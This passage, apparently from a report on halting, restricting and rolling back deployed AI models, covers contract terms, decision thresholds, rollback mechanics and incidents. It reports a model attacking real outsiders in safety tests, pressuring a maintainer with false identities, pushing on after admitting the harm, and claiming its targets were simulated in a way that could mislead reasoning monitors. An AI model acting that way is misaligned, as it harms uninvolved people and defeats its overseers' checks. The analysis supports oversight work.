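AWS's credit scale shows how that pressure could arise. If a halt counts as downtime and lasts 35 hours, the bank's credit is about $7,100. If it lasts 37 hours, monthly uptime falls below 95% and the credit is the whole remaining bill, about $28,500. A provider with thousands of such customers would have a strong reason to switch the model back on in the 35th hour, even if its engineers had not finished testing the repair.

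O'Brien and colleagues did not draft a clause or say which common contract terms would make it harder to halt a model. Two terms in the 2025 agreement might do so: a right to suspend that depends on how the customer uses the model, and a promise to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

OpenAI has a clearer procedure for intellectual property claims than for a model that deceives people, which would lead to a dispute over the meaning of "use". If OpenAI reasonably believes that part of its services is likely to attract an infringement claim, it must either obtain the right to continue the service, or replace or modify it. If neither is commercially practicable, it may end the agreement and refund prepaid amounts for unused services. Customers must promptly follow an instruction to stop using the service. Much of this procedure could be adapted for safety.

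For the bank, a halt clause might contain the following terms.

| Part of the clause | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider has evidence that a model is seriously misleading or harming people, or evading its controls, whatever the cause. A suspicion is enough for the first 72 hours. |
| Scope | The provider uses the mildest measure likely to work, and other models stay available. |
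| Notice | The provider alerts customers at once, starting with those whose services protect life or safety. It gives a reason within 24 hours and an update every day. |
| Fallback | The provider offers an earlier version if that version is safe. The bank maintains a way to block cards without the model and tests it twice a year. |
| Uptime | The halt appears in the uptime figures. The provider pays a fixed credit that does not grow with the length of the halt. |
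| Restoration | The repaired model passes the test that exposed the fault and a general set of safety tests. In severe cases an outside reviewer checks the results. |

Several of these terms follow suggestions by O'Brien and colleagues, who propose that developers contact safety-critical customers first, write fallback plans into contracts, and involve outside testers before restoring a model. They concede that customers may agree to maintain a fallback and then neglect it, which is why the bank's clause requires tests.

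The trigger for suspension would be the hardest part to agree on. A trigger limited to catastrophes wouldn't help the bank's cardholders, and one that covered any false answer would let the provider halt every model it sells. For known kinds of failure, the contract could set a threshold, such as false claims of completed actions in more than 1% of test conversations. The clause also needs a general ground for suspension, because no one can set a threshold for a fault nobody has imagined yet. The 72-hour limit would stop a provider from suspending a model for weeks on a vague suspicion.

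Anthropic could add a clause like this to its standard terms with 30 days' notice. OpenAI could do the same for customers who accepted its terms online, but those with signed order forms would mostly keep their old terms until they signed new ones. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, most of which are not public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI released only some of the language of its revised contract with the Pentagon. Private contracts may already contain an explicit right to halt, or may restrict that right more than the standard terms do.

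### The customer's objection

A customer could object that a broad halt clause makes the uptime promise meaningless. As with error budgets, the provider could label ordinary outages as halts or test too little, and only the provider would have the evidence.

Customers on standard terms have little to lose from a halt clause. Anthropic promises them no uptime and can already suspend their access because its costs have risen. The clause would give them reasons for a halt, updates and a test for restoring service, none of which they have now. The objection is much stronger for a bank that has negotiated a 99.9% uptime commitment and perhaps paid extra for it.

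That bank's contract could permit the halt and still make the provider pay a fixed credit. At 10% of a normal month's bill, the credit would be $3,000. Because it would not grow with the length of the halt, the provider would have less reason to bring the model back too early. The provider would save little or nothing by labelling a two-hour outage a safety halt, since it would owe about the same under the cloud companies' scales. It could save money by mislabelling a two-day outage, so the clause should require a signed safety finding when the halt begins, before anyone knows how long it will last.

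A fixed credit, however, makes short precautionary halts expensive. A provider that earns $100 million a month from a model would owe $10 million for stopping it for an hour to investigate a suspicion. The contract could waive the credit for the first few hours of halts each quarter and rely on the signed finding to prevent abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers share the cost through a fund, like shipowners' mutual insurance clubs, that would cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. Its members would need rules against careless testing, or cautious companies would be paying for careless companies' halts.

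## From first warning to the decision to halt

Even with a clear contractual right to halt a model, a provider has to notice that something is wrong, and someone has to decide to act. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues adapted a procedure for this from guidance on computer security incidents. It has four stages:

- **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, chooses the warning signs that will trigger a response and settles who decides.
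- **Monitoring.** Staff collect evidence about the deployed model and sort real incidents from false alarms.
- **Execution.** The developer restricts or halts the model, contains the damage, starts on a repair and moves customers to a fallback.
- **Recovery.** The developer tests the repaired model, decides whether to restore it and finds out why nobody caught the fault earlier.

### Thresholds and the authority to act

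Agreeing on a threshold in advance can prevent an argument during an emergency. In the 2023 paper's biological weapons example, the developer calls an emergency meeting if there is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Safety-critical customers keep the model, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem. Staff would also train with general severity thresholds for faults that nobody has predicted.

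Some triggers have to be automatic because people are too slow. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A filter has to block a pathogen design before the user receives it, since nobody can take the design back afterwards.

Automatic triggers respond only to what they measure, though. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to 15% of requests at one in the morning, and to 30% an hour later. The developer has set the service to shut down for all but essential customers if users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go to other software. If the 3% refers to all answers, and everyone who sees a bad one reports it, the shutdown begins only when 30% of answers are bad.

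A lower threshold would be crossed sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff who get too many stop taking them seriously. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest low thresholds for mild steps, such as filtering answers, and high ones for a shutdown.

In the same scenario, the night team works out by 5 a.m. that something has tampered with customers' requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The team leader can do this only because the company delegated that authority beforehand.

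Toyota delegates much further, letting any worker on its production line pull the Andon cord to stop the line over a defect. Amazon similarly lets customer service agents pull a product from sale after reports of defects. The people who first notice a fault rarely have much authority. At an AI provider, they might be support agents who have read three complaints about cards that the bank never blocked.

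However, a support agent with the power to halt a model could cut off thousands of customers, while a Toyota worker stops only one line. Even at Toyota, pulling the cord first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem in time. A provider could copy this by letting any employee raise an alarm. The engineer on call would then have, say, 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before having to switch to the previous version. A senior manager, or a named deputy on nights and holidays, would still have to approve withdrawing the model from everyone.

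Restarting can require much more approval than stopping. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca paused its vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. In such cases an independent safety board investigates and recommends what to do, and regulators review the recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. A rule like this protects people from a premature restart, but it makes managers more reluctant to stop.

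### What laboratories have promised

The thresholds that AI labs publish mostly concern dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers changes to two thresholds in the company's safety policy, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological or chemical weapons. A model could mislead every cardholder at the bank without approaching either threshold. The report also covers how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models. Some checks run after the model has acted, while other measures can block an action before it does damage.

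Companies have published less about who may stop a model. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework gave the chief executive or a delegate the final decision on deployment, with advice from an internal safety group. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised procedures and exercises for emergencies in which it might have to restrict access to a deployed model. Neither document specified who would be on duty at night or on weekends, or what that person could switch off. Such plans still seem immature across the industry. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing incident-response playbooks third among the most cost-effective steps for the field.

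A promise not to release a dangerous model is easier to keep than a promise to withdraw one, because before release no customer depends on the model and a delay mainly costs the company sales it has not yet made. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record partly by saying it had held Mythos back for four months.

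Anthropic also promised in its 2025 policy to take a model off the market and substitute a less capable one if the model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide and interim measures were not enough. But the promise depended on the model having a dangerous ability, and the policy did not specify how much misbehaviour would justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

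Companies have withdrawn models quickly when few people relied on them. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depended on it.

A company may also release a model despite knowing about a problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch. In simulations with its cybersecurity filters switched off, the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). OpenAI released the model with its filters in place. If the model later behaved similarly for a customer, OpenAI would have to decide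 whether that behavior was worse than the risk it had already accepted.

### Why misbehaviour is slow to confirm

A provider usually learns of an outage within minutes, because error codes pile up and customers all report the same problem. Misbehaviour can be harder to detect, because it may affect only one answer in a hundred, on certain subjects, and the people who receive the bad answers may not recognise them. The three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were hard to find for the same reasons, although they were faults in Anthropic's serving system, not in the model's training.

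| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Software chose the wrong next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5; suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

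Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. On 29 August a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers and complaints jumped, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two. They deployed the fix 30 days after the first bug appeared. It reached the rest of Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September, and Amazon's Bedrock later.

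A test can easily miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose a provider puts 200 questions to a model that normally gets six of them wrong. With the fault, it would get between seven and eight wrong on average, but chance alone often moves the count by two or three. The provider would need several thousand questions to detect the difference reliably. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the model would get about 37 of the 200 wrong and the fault would be obvious.

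The bugs also appeared more often in some settings than in others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. A Google Cloud customer could have run careful tests and honestly reported that nothing was wrong. The word-selection bug was even less consistent, since the same request might work one moment and fail the next, depending on what the server had done before. A workaround from December 2024 hid this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause.

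Because the three bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, the complaints did not point to any single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they often kept engineers from examining the answers people were complaining about. The company has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on live systems.

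Full records do not guarantee quick discovery either. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth case, which dated from January and which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed more closely, and found nothing else as serious. All four cases came from tests, where the developer can read everything, which it often can't do with customers' conversations.

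### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

Sooner or later someone has to decide on incomplete evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *h* the harm per hour if it is real and the model keeps running, and *c* the cost per hour of halting. Continuing has an expected cost of *p × h* per hour, while halting costs *c* whether or not the fault is real. Halting is therefore better when

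*p × h > c*, or equivalently *p > c/h*.

Suppose the model behind the bank's assistant also serves many other banks. A real fault would do $5 million of harm an hour, and a halt would cost everyone together $2 million an hour. The provider should then halt if it thinks the fault is more than 40% likely to be real. If a fallback, such as a button in the bank's app for blocking a card, removes 70% of the cost of halting, *c* falls to $600,000 an hour and the threshold falls to 12%.

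Suppose one update in 20 introduces a serious fault, and the complaints received would be ten times as likely with such a fault as without one. The odds of a fault were 1 to 19 before the complaints and are 10 to 19 after them, which is a probability of about 34%. The provider should keep the model running if customers have no fallback and halt it if they do, although the evidence is the same in both cases.

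Milder steps have lower thresholds. If stopping the assistant from discussing card disputes costs the provider $200,000 an hour and prevents 80% of the harm, the provider should do it once *p* exceeds 5%. A rollback may cost almost nothing, as when OpenAI replaced an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Anthropic acted on a weak suspicion in September 2025, when its engineers rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 even though they could not reproduce the word-selection bug there.

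The rule has important gaps, which can move the threshold a long way.

| Situation | Harm per hour that a halt prevents | Cost per hour of halting | Halt when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $5 million | $2 million | 40% |
| Customers have a fallback | $5 million | $0.6 million | 12% |
| The fault could also cause a rare disaster | $25 million | $2 million | 8% |
| The provider counts only its own losses | $1 million | $2 million | Never |

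In the third row, a real fault also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of causing an irreversible disaster that costs $20 billion, which adds an average of $20 million an hour. Nobody could estimate that chance with much confidence, and if it were 1 in 10,000 the threshold would be about 29%. When the estimates are very uncertain, a provider has a reason to favour halting, because it can reverse a halt the next morning but not a death or the release of a pathogen design.

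In the last row, the provider bears the whole cost of the halt but only $1 million of the harm, while cardholders and banks bear the rest. A provider that counted only its own losses would then leave the model running even if it were certain of the fault. But customers also bear much of the cost of a halt. If the provider's share of that cost were only $200,000, its threshold would be 20%, and it would stop models too readily.

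Waiting can also be useful because it may provide evidence. Suppose *p* is 50%, so the rule is to halt, but the fault shows up only in live traffic, and one more hour of it would settle whether the fault is real. If the provider halts at once, it will need 24 hours to find out by other means or finish a repair, at a cost of $48 million. If it runs the model for the extra hour, the expected harm is $2.5 million. There is then a 50% chance that it has to halt for the remaining 23 hours, which adds $23 million on average. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $25.5 million, much less than the cost of halting at once.

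The argument for waiting another hour to gather evidence is open to abuse, because a manager who doesn't want to halt the model can always ask for more time. It also fails if the model might cause a disaster during that hour. A provider can often get the same evidence more safely by replaying recorded conversations on a separate copy of the model, if its privacy rules allow. If it can't, it should decide beforehand what result would change its mind and when it will stop waiting.

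### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

A test by UK AISI in July 2026 led to a quick decision to stop, but the question about the model customers were using was much less clear. The institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure models' hacking skills, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. As was then usual, it gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

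Between 25 and 28 July, models in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible without going beyond the permitted limits, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

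Nobody was watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began to review the model's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, it had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. UK AISI acted before it understood why the model had done this, and a week later it still could not say to what extent the model had believed it was in a simulation. Halting first was clearly right under the decision rule, because stopping a test causes little disruption and no customers depended on this one.

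Anthropic does not appear to have suspended Mythos 5 for its customers, and the two organisations' public statements suggest why. The institute said that the configurations it had tested were not commercially available, and that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the test ran without the safeguards on the company's general-release models, such as Fable 5. In its first public comment, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

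The missing safeguards are a better argument for keeping Fable 5 in service than for keeping Mythos 5 in service. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safety classifiers, but only to invited organisations that do defensive security work. By August, there was little doubt that the model was capable of this conduct. The uncertainty was about *h*, the harm it might do when used by a few professional customers who were presumably watching it more closely than most. One could argue for continuing on those grounds, but the argument depends on how well those customers supervised the model, which outsiders could not easily check.

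Anthropic instead changed its own practices. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed this incident and the earlier break-ins on poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both when it released earlier models, so a threshold for withdrawal would have had to specify how severe the behaviour must be.

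### What the October reports found

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. In the institute's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the most serious run from a summary of the model's earlier work, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would cause harm, but it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

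A provider investigating a suspect model can't learn much by questioning it. Mythos 5 could give the right answer in conversation and do the opposite during a long task. Five other models also often carried out attacks after saying the attacks would harm real people, though Mythos 5 had the most pronounced problems overall.

Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. Anthropic concluded that such claims would probably have caused its after-the-fact monitor to miss an earlier incident with Mythos 5. In the UK test, the alert came from unusual network traffic and did not depend on what the model said about itself.

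### Bringing a model back

O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to bring in outside testers and check that the repair has not caused new faults before restoring a model. If the model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe, they would set an extremely high bar for its return, and might never allow it.

Tests may not settle the matter. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's later model Mythos 5.1 in only 0.3%. Opus 5.5 never did. If Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos 5 in July and offered one of the later models as the repaired version, these figures would look like excellent grounds for restoring service.

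But the later Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were taking a safety test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in just 2% of samples. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic is more optimistic and suggests that better training may have contributed. Both explanations could be partly true, and a provider deciding whether to restore a model would need to know which mattered more.

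Outside reviewers can help, but they need time and the company's cooperation. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to review Anthropic's earlier incidents over an initial eight weeks. Under the invented figures above, a halt that long would cost about $2.7 billion. In September Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, which would be the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

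A gradual return would let a provider learn from real use while limiting the damage. The bank could give the repaired assistant 5% of its conversations at first. Whenever the assistant told a customer that the bank had blocked a card, simple software could check the bank's records and alert staff if the card was still active. This check would work even if the model could recognise a test, because it compares what the assistant told a real customer with what the bank did.

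## Restricting, rolling back and shutting down a model

Once someone has decided to act, engineers have to change a system that is still serving customers. O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible changes into five groups. The times in this table are rough estimates for a model accessed through an API.

| Measure | What changes | Time to take effect | What keeps running | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
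| Limits on users | The gateway rejects some accounts, or accepts only approved ones | Minutes | The whole model, for everyone else | A fault that affects all users |
| Limits on frequency | The gateway caps requests, tool calls, users or applications | Minutes | The whole model, at lower volume | Harm from a single answer |
| Limits on abilities | Engineers add a filter, shorten the text the model can consider, or retrain it | Minutes to hours for a filter; days or weeks for retraining | Most functions | Faults the filter doesn't recognise |
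| Limits on uses | The provider bans some applications, removes tools or offers a narrower model | Minutes for a tool; weeks for the rest | Permitted uses | The same fault in a permitted use |
| Shutdown | Servers stop serving the model, or lose power | Minutes | Other models on other servers | Copies held elsewhere; completed actions |

### What each measure can do

Limits on users work best when a few people cause most of the harm. They can also cover a whole country. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* describes how OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the Italian data protection authority. But a provider often can't identify the people using its model. If a bank offers its cardholders an assistant built on the model, the provider knows the bank but not the cardholders, so it would need the bank's help to block one of them. Blocking users also doesn't help when the assistant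 misleads honest customers.

Restricting a model to approved customers can also fail, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a powerful model leaks, and people use it to find ways past the filters on another company's model. That company considers serving only approved customers, but because of this risk it removes its own model for everyone.

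Limits on how often customers can use a model suit harm that grows with volume, such as spam or mass hacking attempts. In another scenario, a developer lets customers send more requests per hour. Agents that used to hit the limit a few minutes into each hour can now work without a break, and some users use them for political sabotage and industrial espionage. The developer restores the old limit and keeps it for several months. Capping the bank's assistant at half as many conversations would halve the number of people it misled, but it would also turn away half of the customers it could have helped.

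Ways of limiting a model's abilities differ most in how quickly they can be applied. A filter could hold back any answer in which the assistant says it has blocked a card, but it would probably miss "your account is safe now", which misleads the customer just as badly. Resetting long conversations helps only if the model goes wrong late in them. Retraining can address the cause, but it takes longer and may not remove the ability. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. Someone may later find a prompt that brings the behaviour back.

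A provider can forbid customers to use the model where a failure could cause serious harm, but it can enforce the ban only if it knows what they are building. Removing a tool is faster but can backfire. If the bank takes away the assistant's card-blocking tool and changes nothing else, the assistant may keep saying that it has blocked cards when it no longer can.

A shutdown can also be more or less drastic. The developer can take the model off the market, cut the power to its servers, or keep it offline until an independent reviewer approves its return. The developer can also destroy the model and its data, which prevents anyone from stealing or restarting the developer's copies but destroys evidence. If the engineers don't yet know why the model misbehaved, they will want to keep a copy on an isolated machine.

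### How a rollback works

O'Brien and colleagues mention reverting to an earlier model but don't explain how to do it. A typical rollback has five steps.

1. Before the update, the provider saves the old version with everything that shaped its behaviour: weights, standing instructions, filters, settings and serving software.
2. Engineers load the old version onto enough machines to handle some of the traffic.
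3. They direct requests to those machines in batches.
4. After each batch, they look for errors and repeat the test that exposed the fault.
5. They convert the remaining machines and make sure that no automatic process reinstalls the faulty version.

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1,000 servers that can together handle a million requests an hour, and customers send 900,000. Each server takes 20 minutes to load the old version and can't handle requests while it loads. If the engineers reload 5% of the servers at a time, they need 20 batches, which take 6 hours 40 minutes. Some customers still get answers from the faulty version until the last batch starts reloading. Batches of 20% take only 1 hour 40 minutes in total, but they cut capacity to 800,000 requests an hour, so the service refuses about one request in nine.

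| Servers reloading at once | Time to finish | Requests refused | Requests the faulty version answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 hours 40 minutes | 0 | 3,000,000 |
| 10% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0 | 1,500,000 |
| 20% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 167,000 | 667,000 |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 300,000 | 0 |

Reloading servers in batches of 10% is better than in batches of 5%, as long as no other servers fail. Reloading them faster than that means refusing more requests. If the fault spoils one answer in 100, batches of 10% produce 15,000 bad answers, while reloading every server at once produces none but refuses 300,000 requests, or 20 for each bad answer avoided. That may be worth it if the model falsely tells people that it has blocked their stolen cards, but not if it only flatters them. If the fault spoils one answer in ten, reloading every server at once refuses two requests for each bad answer avoided.

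Reloading every server at once is risky because the old version may fail to start. A sensible compromise is to reload one small batch, check it, and then reload the rest quickly. If demand falls to 60% of capacity at night, engineers can wait until then, reload 40% of the servers at a time and finish in an hour without refusing anyone. However, a serious fault may do too much damage while they wait.

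A provider that keeps the old version running on spare servers can switch in minutes, but a full spare set would double the number of chips it needs. Changing the standing instructions takes far fewer resources, because the server adds them as text to each conversation and engineers can replace them without reloading the weights.

Rolling back the model leaves its existing conversations unchanged. If the assistant has wrongly told a customer that the bank blocked her card, that statement stays in the conversation, and the old version may treat it as true and repeat it. The bank would have to restart such conversations and contact the customers. The old version may also have faults, such as a security hole that the update closed.

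### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of its rollback of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025, and all users had it by Friday. The new version flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including some to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which kinds of answer a model learns to give more often. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited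 flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The tests it did have looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

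OpenAI watched the reaction for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that all free users had the old version again and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day, in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

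OpenAI therefore needed longer to recognise the fault than to remove it, even though 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and many were complaining. It hadn't announced the update, because it expected users to barely notice. This probably made the fault harder to recognise, since customers who don't know about an update are less likely to blame it for strange answers. Outsiders tried to work out what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its instructions, and that he compared them with the ones in use after the rollback.

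OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and doesn't mention the testers. In the later one, OpenAI admits that it overrode the testers' doubts, which is a more useful explanation because it identifies a decision the company could have made differently. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

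This halt was relatively easy because OpenAI had a recent version that worked. Neither account mentions an interruption to the service. Users got back a model they already knew, whereas OpenAI's later decision to retire GPT-4o altogether led to protests.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI had a more urgent problem on 8 July 2025, when Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), is that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had brought back old instructions. Staff noticed the bad posts in the morning. By the time xAI disabled Grok's replies, the update had been live for 16 hours.

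xAI halted Grok in stages. The chatbot appeared to stop posting text in public by Tuesday afternoon but went on posting images for a while, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Then the images stopped too. With Grok silent, the engineers could look for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and testing what happened. They blamed three passages, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep posts engaging. These had led it to copy the views of whoever it was talking to, extremists included.

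NPR links the behaviour to a different change, made over the weekend, which added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have contributed. xAI removed the added line on Tuesday. Restoring only the previous system prompt might have left the old instructions in place, because they came from another part of the software. The first step of a rollback therefore has to preserve more than the weights.

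The pause stopped the posts, and xAI restored Grok within days, after removing the old code and reworking the system. But the pause also cut off everyone who used Grok's public account for ordinary questions. That loss seems acceptable for a chatbot on a social network, though it would be much more serious for a model that handled hospital referrals.

### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

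During its next crisis, xAI left most of Grok running. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. This was more misuse than misbehaviour, since Grok did what people asked, but it is a good test of partial restrictions. Between 31 December and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

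On 9 January, Nolan (2026) reported that X had limited image requests to paying subscribers. The following week, X announced a ban on editing images to show real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis". The ban also applied to paying subscribers (TechSpot, 2026), but users had several ways to reach the same model.

| Way to reach Grok | After the first restriction | After the second restriction |
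|---|---|---|
| Asking Grok's public account on X | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only; no real people in revealing clothing |
| The "edit image" button on X | Open to everyone | Still worked for free users on 15 January |
| Grok's own app and website | Free | Still produced sexual images in private |

Gold pointed out the gaps in the first restriction in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*. The Washington Times (2026) found that the button still worked after the second restriction, and Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website remained open.

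The restrictions reduced the harm. The number of public images fell sharply after the first, and after the second Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it would still produce leotards and one-piece swimsuits. However, when nine Reuters reporters sent Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other in mid-January, it produced sexualised versions for 45 of 55 requests, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In many cases they told Grok that the person was vulnerable. In late January it complied with 29 of 43 requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts from the reporters. Desmarais (2026) reported a separate analysis of user-generated content from mid-January, which found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

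Regulators had less information. Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced the new rules. An announcement is weak evidence that a restriction works, and any regulator could repeat the Reuters test, which was small and cheap.

A larger study suggests that the problem lasted at least until spring. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had produced an image. A language model flagged 2,643 as suspicious, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of these (3.05% of the total) a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 cases in which users said the picture showed themselves, the share is 2.94%.

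The restrictions may have removed most of the problem, but comparing that 3% with the January estimate, in which at least 41% of the images were sexualised, does not establish this. The January figure includes images that nobody had confirmed to be non-consensual, and the spring study has no data from before the restrictions. Neither figure covers the private app and website.

The requests help explain why the filter let some through. Only 5% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, the example X had named in its ban. Far more users asked for clothing to show more skin, or for costumes such as a bunny suit. Some sent one picture of a woman and another of an outfit and asked Grok to combine them. Others had Grok undo a couple of buttons in one request and change the pose in the next. Fontana and colleagues recommend that filters check the whole conversation,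 including the pictures, because each step may look innocent on its own.

If X had blocked each account straight after its first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, provided that no blocked user opened a new account. The cases came from 839 accounts, and nine of these produced a fifth of the total. Blocking accounts would also have left the image tool available to people who used it harmlessly.

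### How often organisations restrict or withdraw AI systems

Most AI incidents get less attention than Grok did. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines how organisations usually respond, using 9,705 entries from three public databases and one news article for each entry. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the responses reported in each article and found none in 2,803 of them. The researchers then used it to sort the responses in 6,893 of the remaining articles into 32 types.

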